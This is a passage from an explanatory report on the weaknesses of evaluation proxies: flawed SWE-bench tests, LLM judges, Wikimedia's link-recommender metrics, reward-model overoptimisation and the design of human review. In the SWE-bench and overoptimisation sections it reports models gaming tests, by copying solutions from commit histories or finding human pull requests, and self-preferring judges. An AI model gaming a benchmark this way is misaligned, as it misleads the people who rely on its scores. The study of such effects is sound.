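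Strict tests don't necessarily change how models rank. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) audited the SWE-Milestone benchmark for tests that depend on a name or file path that the task description neither states nor implies. Such tests affected 25 of the 98 graded tasks. Parts of the code with an unstated requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. The tests favoured models that reproduced the names the original programmers had chosen. Removing the affected tests shifted scores within individual repositories but left the overall ranking much the same.

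Ding looked at four other benchmarks. Hidden requirements affected a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but almost none in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. The problem therefore seems to come mostly from pairing a test with a description written for another purpose.

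### Tests that pass bad patches

In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers rated whether tests were too strict, but they had no rating for tests that were too lax and could only mention this in a comment. A programmer who has just fixed a bug writes tests to confirm that fix, and has little reason to anticipate every wrong fix somebody else might try.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *SWE-ABS* by writing harder tests. They had GPT-5 generate tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach. They also had it write subtly wrong patches that passed every test, then add tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified.

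The new tests failed 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.82. The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

These estimates depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers check the patches. *UTBoost* (2025) had used a language model to add tests in a simpler way, and only 105 of the same 11,041 patches failed its tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier checks of other systems. One found that 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong but passed the tests, and the other found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

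Adding tests can also add unfair ones. Yu and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details of the original solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, 1,683 patches, or 15%, would have failed the new tests, and the rank correlation would have been 0.86.

Some cases are hard to classify. One task asks for a change in how the web framework Django passes a password to another program. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches passed them but would fail if the password were a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, and the original programmer did handle that case. But the issue summary they print doesn't mention numbers, so a reviewer using OpenAI's categories might call the new test too wide. Only someone who knows the project can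 judge what the issue implicitly requires, and therefore whether a test is too strict or too lax.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A patch that works may still be unacceptable, for example because it lacks documentation, ignores the project's style or is so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared tests with human review.

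METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the first comparison, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large repositories. It passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the tests and the reviewers disagreed on just those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not work properly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do a task from scratch.

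The second comparison was larger and used real maintainers. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. To see how consistent their standards were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

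METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate, which was 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

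The reasons for rejection varied between models. GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems than those of the recent Claude models, so a ranking based on tests alone could mislead a team that has to maintain the code. Maintainers also rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which the tests should have caught.

METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's much higher figure does not contradict this, because OpenAI counted faulty tests on a selection of difficult tasks, while METR counted good patches that had failed. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad, so the two counts can differ.

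The gap may exaggerate the models' weaknesses in practice. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a pull request after a maintainer's comments. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

A later experiment suggests that instructions alone are not enough. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real reviewers' comments, with separate tests for whether the code worked and whether it met the requirements. Four language models produced 644 working repairs, but 221 of these (34%) broke a requirement given in the task.

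### Answers that models have already seen

SWE-bench consists of public code, which companies also use to train models. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked whether this affected scores by comparing models' results on tasks from before 2023 with their results on later tasks, and found little difference for most models. But those models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, and the training data of later models could include the fixes themselves.

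In its 2026 account, OpenAI reports direct evidence that models remembered tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns of conversation to find out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

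Strict tests and remembered answers can distort scores more together than either does alone. If every model had to guess, an unfair test would lower all their scores, but a model that remembers the answer has an advantage. One Django test requires a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version added a parameter with that name. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set that seemed to have fewer such problems.

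OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after five months. By July, the best score on the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks to reach 80.3%. It could have passed some because the tests were lax, and others by remembering or correctly guessing a hidden requirement.

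Models can also find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 comparison because the model had found the human-written pull request on GitHub.

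Scores on both sets still circulate. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published scores for new models that spring with footnotes about memorisation. Ganhotra wants every score to come with a record of how people checked the tasks, which hidden requirements the tests contain and what the developers did about leakage, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

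### Labels written by a language model

Developers label data with a language model by writing a prompt that contains the question, the answer to be judged and instructions, such as a scale or a list of criteria. They usually include a reference answer if they have one. The model returns a verdict, which a program records as the label. Unlike a code test, this method works for almost any kind of output, including essays and search results.

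Labels written by language models can be quite accurate when the task is simple. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's internal activity predicts whether it will solve a maths problem. They had GPT-4o mini label the answers in the training data as correct or incorrect. For the test data from one of the two models, they paid master's students to judge the answers. On 1,000 answers from each of three sets of problems, the students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9%, 93.4% and 94.8%.

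Those figures are high enough for many purposes, but the researchers advise caution, and some of their own results show why. For the second model, Mistral-7B, the test labels all came from GPT-4o mini. On one set of problems, the researchers' method predicted success with 67.1% accuracy and a simpler method with 65.5%, a difference of 16 answers in 1,000. The students' verdicts suggest that GPT-4o mini was wrong 5.2% of the time on the same set of problems. If it was wrong as often here, about 52 labels in 1,000 were wrong. Correcting as few as eight of those could produce a tie, because each correction can make one method's score fall by one answer and the other's rise by one.

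Comparing an answer with a reference is also one of the easiest judgements to automate. Agreement was much lower for the social workers' notes that Lin and colleagues studied.

### Can a language model replace the people who judge search results?

Researchers have argued about this question most in search evaluation. At TREC, assessors traditionally read the passages that competing systems return and grade how well each answers the query. They can't read everything, so good passages often have no label, as in MS MARCO. A language model can grade many more passages at a much lower cost.

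UMBRELA, released in 2024, is an open-source version of a method Microsoft developed for its Bing search engine. It uses a language model to grade each passage from 0 to 3. Upadhyay and colleagues tried it on systems entered in a TREC competition that year and found that it ranked them much as human assessors did. They argued that such labels could replace human ones, at least for ranking systems.

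Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued against using language models to judge relevance in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. If a model's grades count as the truth, a search system gets the best possible score by agreeing with the model. A system that recognises relevant passages better than the model will lose points wherever the two differ. The labels may therefore be adequate for evaluating ordinary systems but not those that improve on the model.

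A high average can hide this. Suppose ten systems each answer 1,000 questions. The judge correctly labels every answer to 900 of the questions. The other 100 are too hard for it, and it marks every answer to them wrong. Nine of the systems can't answer the hard questions either, so the judge labels their answers correctly. The tenth system answers 80 of the hard questions correctly.

| | Each of the nine ordinary systems | The tenth system |
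|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 900 easier questions | 850 | 840 |
| Correct answers to the 100 hard questions | 0 | 80 |
| True accuracy | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The judge makes 80 mistakes in 10,000 labels, so it agrees with the truth 99.2% of the time. But all 80 mistakes are about the best system, so the judge ranks that system last. The rank correlation over many systems can be high despite the same fault, since misplacing one system at the top hardly affects it. Developers should check agreement separately for each system, especially the strongest ones.

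Clarke and Dietz made a similar objection to UMBRELA in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They doubted that agreement on existing systems showed that the labels would work for better future systems. They also described a competition entry designed to exploit automatic grading, which did better under the automatic labels than under human assessment. Many search systems already use a language model to rank passages, so a system can resemble the judge even if nobody intends to exploit automatic grading. Balog, Metzler and Qin reported in 2025 that language-model judges favoured search systems based on language models.

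Language models used as judges can also be biased towards their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare their own summaries with summaries written by others. The models tended to choose their own, and this bias grew stronger after the researchers trained them to identify their own summaries more accurately. A developer who uses one company's model to compare several companies' models may therefore give that company an advantage. A sample of human labels can reveal such a bias, but there are mathematical limits on how much labelling this approach can save.

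### Language models as reviewers of code

By 2026, developers were combining the two kinds of label, using language models to write tests and to check tests written by people. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that the usual check on a new test is too weak. A generated test can fail on the faulty code and pass on the official fix, as SWE-bench requires, but still accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. Their benchmark checks generated tests against 82,579 patches written by coding models to see whether the tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones.

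OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a direct comparison between AI and human reviewers. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then ran tests and read the surrounding code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision from their summaries. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The review using agents identified 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers' review identified 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so both totals could be too low.

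The largest difference was over lax tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' route. To notice a lax test, a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass it, which is probably harder than spotting an unexplained name in a test. Developers who relied only on the agents would tend to leave in the faults that make scores too high.

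*FrontierCode*, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Cognition says in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the benchmark's 150 tasks and wrote the criteria themselves. Ordinary tests check some of the criteria. A language model judges others, such as readability, and can adapt a test so that a good patch doesn't fail for using a different function name. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

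One such criterion concerns a warning that spans several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new warning function, as the task required, but printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text either way, so the patch would probably pass an ordinary test. But the maintainer considered it unacceptable because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, that model had the highest scores, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

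Cognition reports far fewer grading errors on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, but outsiders can't easily check this because it keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers the current version, lists the benchmark's reliability as "Not enough info".

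## Why do some developers decline to tune on the proxy?

Tuning means choosing a model's settings, features or version because they raise its score on a particular test set. Gerlach and colleagues could easily have tuned their link recommender, since each test took only some computing time, but they decided against it. They considered the scores "satisfactory at the moment" and wrote that manual evaluation, or feedback from editors, would be "a more promising approach".

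They passed up some small gains by doing so. Their model used seven features, and they retrained it without each one in turn. Removing the phrase-length feature raised precision in Czech by 0.4% and recall by 0.3%, but in Bengali it lowered precision by 1.6% and recall by 1.0%. A developer tuning each language separately would have dropped the feature in Czech and kept it in Bengali, but the researchers used the same seven features for every language. However, they recommend using the test results to help choose the threshold for each language.

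Developers can have three reasons for not tuning on the proxy. The highest score among many versions of a model is usually partly luck. A test set becomes less reliable as people base more decisions on it. And a model tuned to match editors' links will also reproduce the editors' bad habits. Gerlach and colleagues give none of these reasons for their choice. They say only that the scores are good enough, because suggestions should usually be right but need not be perfect. They warn separately that the model can reproduce the overlinking in some articles, which resembles the third reason, but they don't connect this warning with tuning.

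### Picking the highest of many scores

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model. The versions' true precision varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the test adds an independent error to each score, also with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both follow a normal distribution, the scores vary more than the true values do:

standard deviation of the scores = √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028

The highest of 20 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore appears to be 1.87 × 0.028 ≈ 0.053 better than average. Part of this lead is real and part is a lucky error. On average, the real part is

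real share = (true SD)² / ((true SD)² + (error SD)²)

where SD is the standard deviation. Here the real share is 0.0004/0.0008, or one half, so the winner is really only about 0.026 better than average. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| True SD | Error SD | Versions tested | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
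| 0.01 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 20 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

In every row, the winner is still a better choice than a version picked at random, so this kind of luck is a reason to distrust the winning score but only a weak reason not to tune. Tuning helps least when the versions are nearly equal, as they often are once developers have settled the main design and are adjusting details.

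An error of 0.02 is realistic for a small test. In the 2025 log that isarantopoulos opened, an engineer ran the training and the test for Uzbek twice, with 1,000 test sentences each time, and got precision of 0.84 and 0.86 at a threshold of 0.5. With 10,000 English sentences, the random error in precision would be only about 0.003.

But a larger test set doesn't remove errors that come from the labels. If one version is better at finding good links that editors have overlooked, its score will still be too low. These errors can be much larger than 0.02. When the new Italian model replaced the old one, acceptance rose by 11 points even though the two had similar proxy scores.

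### Using the same test set repeatedly

Statistical methods usually assume that analysts test a model on data they have not used before. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that people often reuse the same data, for example by testing many models on it and reporting only the best. This reuse is a bigger problem when each result influences the next attempt.

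As an extreme example, suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and somebody who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 51.6%, which is not very misleading. But suppose this person then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60%, because each score revealed a little about the correct answers and the vote combines this information. On a new test, the same method of voting would score 50%.

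*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams can submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Organisers often limit how many entries a team can submit, or round the scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm shows a team a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. Teams therefore learn almost nothing about the test labels from small, lucky improvements. The algorithm withstood deliberate attacks and worked well on real entries from a competition on the website Kaggle.

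Wikimedia's engineers are less exposed to this problem because they compare relatively few versions and their software normally selects new test sentences when they retrain a model. Other developers commonly tune on a validation set of examples and keep a separate test set for a single final check. Both methods prevent a model from scoring well merely because its developers tuned it to particular sentences. But new sentences from Wikipedia will contain the same kinds of unwelcome links as the old ones, so neither method stops a model from scoring higher by copying such links.

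### Links to countries and continents

A habit of this kind produced the links to countries and continents that engineers filtered out of the English model in 2025. Editors had added a great many of these links despite the style guide, and the recommender learned to suggest more. According to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the suggestions had become an obstacle to offering the feature to more English editors.

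The filtered English model's lower recall reduced its F1 from 0.53 to 0.50, although the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. In the log that isarantopoulos opened, an engineer suggested also filtering the test labels to make the results more consistent.

The comparison is clearer for the Chinese edition. After the complaint from a Chinese Wikipedia user, an engineer trained a new model for that edition without countries and continents. The ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator gives the results for 10,000 sentences at a threshold of 0.5.

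| Chinese model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With countries and continents | 0.783 | 0.432 | 0.557 |
| Without them | 0.812 | 0.387 | 0.524 |

The engineer described the F1 scores as similar and deployed the new model, but F1 had fallen by 3.3 points, which is too much to be chance with this many sentences. A developer tuning on F1 would have kept the old model and ignored what the editors had asked for.

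A rough calculation shows why F1 fell even though precision rose. For every 1,000 labelled links, the old model made about 552 suggestions, of which 432 matched a label. The new one made about 477, of which 387 matched. If the test sentences were the same and nothing else changed, the filter removed 75 suggestions, and 45 of them (60%) matched a label. The remaining suggestions matched 81% of the time, so removing the weaker group improved precision. But F1 can also be written as

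F1 = 2 × matches / (suggestions + labels)

Removing a group of suggestions therefore raises F1 only if the share of them that match a label is less than half the current F1, which is 0.28 here. Editors had linked to countries and continents so often that the share of these suggestions matching a label was far above this level.

Filtering the labels would reverse the result. Suppose the 45 lost matches were all links to countries or continents, and the developers removed those 45 labels. Both models would then match 387 of the remaining 955 labels, but the old model would make more suggestions that match no label.

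| Chinese model, estimated with filtered labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With countries and continents | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Without them | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The labels probably also include links to countries that the old model missed. Removing those too would raise both models' recall, and the new model would still be ahead.

Tuning the threshold on F1 would cause a related problem. In the 2021 results, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3 in all six languages. At those thresholds, precision is below Wikimedia's minimum of 0.75 in every language except Vietnamese.

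Staff did not always put editors' complaints ahead of the score. An earlier ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator lists faults that people had found in the suggestions, such as linking only "London" in "London Underground". According to the ticket, staff might leave a fault alone if fixing it caused problems with precision, recall or running the system at scale. That is sensible for a fault that editors rarely commit themselves, because fixing it will usually improve the score against the labels, but for links to countries the same policy could have left the fault in place.

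A model still picks up editors' bad habits when its developers decline to tune on the test set, because it also learns from editors' links during training. To remove the country links, the engineers needed an explicit rule, which they based on the style guide and on complaints. One engineer considered broadening the rule so that the model would never suggest the 1% of articles with the most incoming links, but kept it to countries and continents. The broader rule would probably have lowered recall further, because how often editors have made a link is one of the model's most useful clues.

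### When developers optimise hard for a metric

If developers optimise strongly enough for an imperfect measure, a model's output can get worse overall while its score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

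Tracking the effect with human judges would have required a very large number of judgements, so the researchers used a fixed reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against those. They used two methods: reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, and best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the score from the original reward model first rose and then fell.

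For reinforcement learning, the original model's score follows the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence.) The constant α reflects how much the early training helps, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and any further training makes the answers worse by the original model's standard.

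Developers would like to know in advance where that peak is. The constants vary fairly predictably with the size of the imitation reward model, but the 2022 experiments found no equally clear rule for the amount of preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

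This problem is more serious than luck among 20 fixed versions, where half of the apparent gain was real however many versions the team tested. That calculation assumed that the proxy's errors were unrelated to how the team produced the versions. Strong optimisation probably breaks this assumption, because it can lead a model towards unusual outputs that the proxy scores very inaccurately.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) evaluated competing systems. The organisers first ranked the systems automatically. For most languages they combined five measures: two language models acting as judges, two programs that compare a translation with a human one, and a program that compares the translation only with the original. People then judged a selection of the systems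 in 16 language pairs.

One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to train it to score well on two measures that closely resembled the organisers' own. One was a larger version of a program used in the automatic ranking, and the other used the same judging method with a different language model. The table gives the human scores, out of 100, for some translations from English in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic score.

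| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best system according to people | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | Algharb, 88.4 | 2nd |
| Czech | 87.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 2nd |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 4th |
| Estonian | 70.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 5th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | Joint 12th |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was a good system in most languages, but the automatic ranking overrated it. The organisers suggest this may be because it was trained on measures similar to those used in the ranking. They saw the same pattern in other systems, at least some of which had used automatic measures in training or to choose between translations. This explanation is likely but not certain, because nobody trained the same system without those measures for comparison.

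Another cause of the Egyptian Arabic result is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Some automatic measures don't take the requested language into account, so they would probably not penalise this mistake. A team tuning on them would have had no reason to switch its system to the dialect. People gave each of the four systems with the best automatic scores less than 4 out of 100. They rated GPT-4.1 and Command A highest, but these two came tenth and fifteenth in the automatic ranking of the 18 systems judged.

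*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned in August that the automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality measure to select one, and said that the human ranking would replace it. But the organisers also used the automatic scores to help decide which systems people would judge, so a good system with poor scores might have been left out. For the following year's competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except, possibly, obvious outliers.

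### The case for tuning

People can't judge enough output to detect small differences between versions. To detect an improvement in precision from 0.80 to 0.82 reliably, developers would need roughly 6,000 human judgements for each version. The six volunteers in 2021 judged 956 links in total. A proxy test on 10,000 English sentences scores about 12,000 suggestions and takes almost no effort to repeat.

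Comparing a limited number of versions also makes a test set of this size only slightly less reliable, provided that the developers choose the versions in advance. If the 12,000 suggestions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives at least a 95% chance that the measured precision of all 20 versions is within 1.7 points of what an unlimited supply of similar sentences would give. With 1,000 versions, the margin grows only to 2.1 points. The guarantee no longer holds if the developers use each result to design the next version, as in the example with random guesses. It also covers only random error, not errors in the labels.

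Large differences are easier to trust. In 2025, an engineer tried replacing 44 separate language models with a single model. Average F1 rose by 2%, but precision fell by as much as 26% in one language, according to the per-language results posted in the log that isarantopoulos opened. Human review of all 44 languages would have been impractical, and a developer who tuned only on the average would have missed that drop.

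Wikimedia's staff have never entirely avoided using the proxy to improve the model. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a researcher published the scores for 301 editions partly so that the team could check whether later changes were improvements. A colleague recalled in the 2025 log that earlier models were "mostly hand-tuned until a researcher was happy with the results". The colleague added that the new training software could run a grid search, which automatically tries many combinations of settings and selects the best. As far as the colleague knew, nobody had yet done this for the link recommender, but the colleague thought such experiments would be "very interesting". An engineer who later tested the software on 50 large editions left grid search switched off.

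### A minimum score for release

Wikimedia's release standard requires a precision of about 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.20, so developers are under less pressure to tune on the proxy than if they were seeking the highest score. Under this standard, a model with a precision of 0.82 has no advantage over one with 0.80 if both have enough recall.

When the engineers retrained the models in 2025, the number of editions that met both requirements rose from 247 to 296. Four editions that had previously passed now failed, mostly by small margins.

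When a model scores close to the minimum, small errors and arbitrary choices can decide whether it passes. The 2021 Bengali model just misses the required precision at a threshold of 0.5 but meets both requirements at 0.6. The staff seem to have treated the requirements as guidelines. In the log that OKarakaya-WMF opened, an engineer listed 24 editions, including Finnish, Thai and Tamil, whose older models Wikimedia had released even though they fell short. The retrained models for all 24 passed.

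The minimum had a more troubling effect in January 2026. Several communities had asked Wikimedia to stop suggesting countries and continents. Letting each community choose would have been technically difficult, so the engineers removed these suggestions from all the editions that used the feature and had a suitable model. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the new models for 33 editions scored below the minimum, though all 33 editions had passed in 2025, and the engineer left them out of the release. About 250 other editions received the new models.

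The engineer did not publish the individual scores or say whether the test labels were filtered the same way. If the labels were not filtered, some of the 33 models may have failed because they no longer suggested the links that editors had complained about. Their editions would then have kept older models that can still suggest those links. But many of the 33 editions are small, and random variation or a lack of data could also explain some of the failures. The Dinka edition, which the engineer dropped before this stage, had only three training examples. Rescoring the old and new models for the 33 editions, with links to countries and continents removed from the labels, would show how many of the new models still fail.

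## When is manual review needed, and can a small sample correct a large proxy set?

Wikimedia had people judge the link recommender's suggestions before it decided to build a feature that used them. In February 2020, according to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, a researcher ran an early version of the algorithm on 20 articles in each of five languages. Ambassadors, who represent the product team in their own language communities, marked each added link as good or bad in four of the languages, and a staff member did so in English.

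| Language | Links reviewed | Good links | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 168 | 145 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 151 | 129 | 0.85 |
| Korean | 76 | 59 | 0.78 |
| English | 84 | 56 | 0.67 |
| Vietnamese | 132 | 68 | 0.52 |

The Vietnamese reviewer found that the algorithm split words in the wrong places. Vietnamese puts spaces between the syllables of a word, so software that splits text at spaces can mistake part of a word for the whole. In a mention of breast cancer, the algorithm linked only the part meaning "cancer", although the edition had an article on breast cancer. In a phrase meaning "satisfy curiosity", it joined the end of one word to the start of the next and linked the result, which means "chronic".

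The algorithm also chose the wrong sense of some words. In a biology article, it linked ordinary uses of "limited" and "position" to articles on limits in mathematics and position in geometry, but left the words for gene and chromosome unlinked. The reviewer feared that newcomers who saw such suggestions would think they should link every word.

Reviewers in other languages noticed different faults. The Korean reviewer objected to links to dates, which the Korean style guide restricts. The Arabic reviewer saw a link on the second mention of a name instead of the first. The Czech reviewer wrote that newcomers would easily spot the few irrelevant links, but that others broke Wikipedia policies that newcomers seldom know.

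In another ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, staff turned these comments into a list of possible improvements that they could not have drawn from a precision figure alone. For example, they wanted the algorithm to stop linking phrases such as "Yet another" and single words inside the names of organisations. They also asked whether it could recognise Arabic nouns with the word for "the" attached.

### When is a review worth the cost?

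Manual review is most needed before a first release, when developers don't yet know whether to trust the proxy score. The review then tests both the model and the proxy. If reviewers see the live service's output, they can also find faults outside the model, such as the encoding error that spoiled the Vietnamese suggestions in 2021.

A manual review is also worth doing when users will run the model on different material from the test set, as they do with the link recommender. Adding more opening sentences to the test set would not fix this mismatch.

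Reviewers are also needed when correctness depends on rules that people often break, such as the style guide's advice against linking countries.

Sometimes the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Two models can both have a precision of 0.80, but one may make obvious mistakes that any newcomer would reject, while the other makes plausible ones that patrollers have to undo.

The case for manual review is weaker when a model is routinely retrained and the software hasn't changed. A proxy score will usually show if the model is broken, and reviewers are unlikely to find new kinds of mistake. With 300 languages to cover, Wikimedia would do better to use its volunteers' time on new editions, new software and editions where people have complained.

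### How to design a review

Reviewers should judge a random sample of the suggestions that users would actually see, at the threshold the live service uses. If developers choose the examples themselves, the share that reviewers approve is a poor guide to the share they would approve among the rest. It is also better to take a few suggestions from each of many articles than many from a few, because suggestions in the same article often succeed or fail together.

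The reviewers should not see the model's probability for a suggestion or the proxy's verdict, since either could influence them. If they are comparing two models, they should not know which model made each suggestion. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) followed similar rules in *Experts, Errors, and Context* when they compared machine translations. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators rated ten versions of the same documents, including some by human translators. Three of the six rated each sentence, and they saw the versions in random order without names.

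Two or more people should judge each item, or at least a good part of the sample. With only one volunteer per language, as in the 2021 review, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a good model or a lenient reviewer. If two reviewers often disagree, the instructions may be incomplete.

The 2020 review shows why reviewers need written criteria. The Vietnamese reviewer described some links on part of a phrase as "not really bad but not good either", and marked them as good because they were still acceptable. A stricter reviewer would have reported a share of good links below 0.52. The Czech reviewer created a "maybe" mark for doubtful cases, and both reviewers asked for a better way to add comments.

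Freitag and colleagues gave their translators much more detailed instructions. The translators highlighted up to five errors per passage and recorded the type and severity of each. The scoring deducted five points for most major errors and one point for most minor ones. This produced a total score and a breakdown of the errors, which showed that most major errors were mistranslated words and phrases. Reviewers of links could use separate marks for a wrong target, a badly chosen phrase and a link that the style guide discourages.

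People can misread even written criteria. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares experts, students, crowdworkers and language models as annotators of opinions in text, reports systematic misreadings of its guidelines. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all misread an instruction in the same way. A short trial, in which everyone judges the same 20 items and then discusses them, can reveal such problems with little effort.

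A second person can also correct the first person's work instead of starting over. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had professional translators revise error marks made by themselves, a colleague or software, and presents evidence that the revised marks were better. But a reviewer who has seen the first verdict isn't giving an independent opinion, so developers can't use this method to measure agreement.

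### How many items do reviewers need to judge?

If reviewers judge n randomly chosen suggestions and approve a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the 2021 review, the English volunteer judged 120 links and approved 78% of them. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/120) ≈ 0.07, so the approval rate for all suggestions is plausibly between 71% and 85%. This margin covers only chance variation in which links the volunteer saw, not how strict the volunteer was. It is also slightly too small because the calculation treats links in the same article as independent.

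Comparing two models takes many more verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between precisions p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about this many links per model:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Precision of the two models | Links to review per model |
|---|---|
| 0.78 and 0.88 | 220 |
| 0.78 and 0.83 | 980 |
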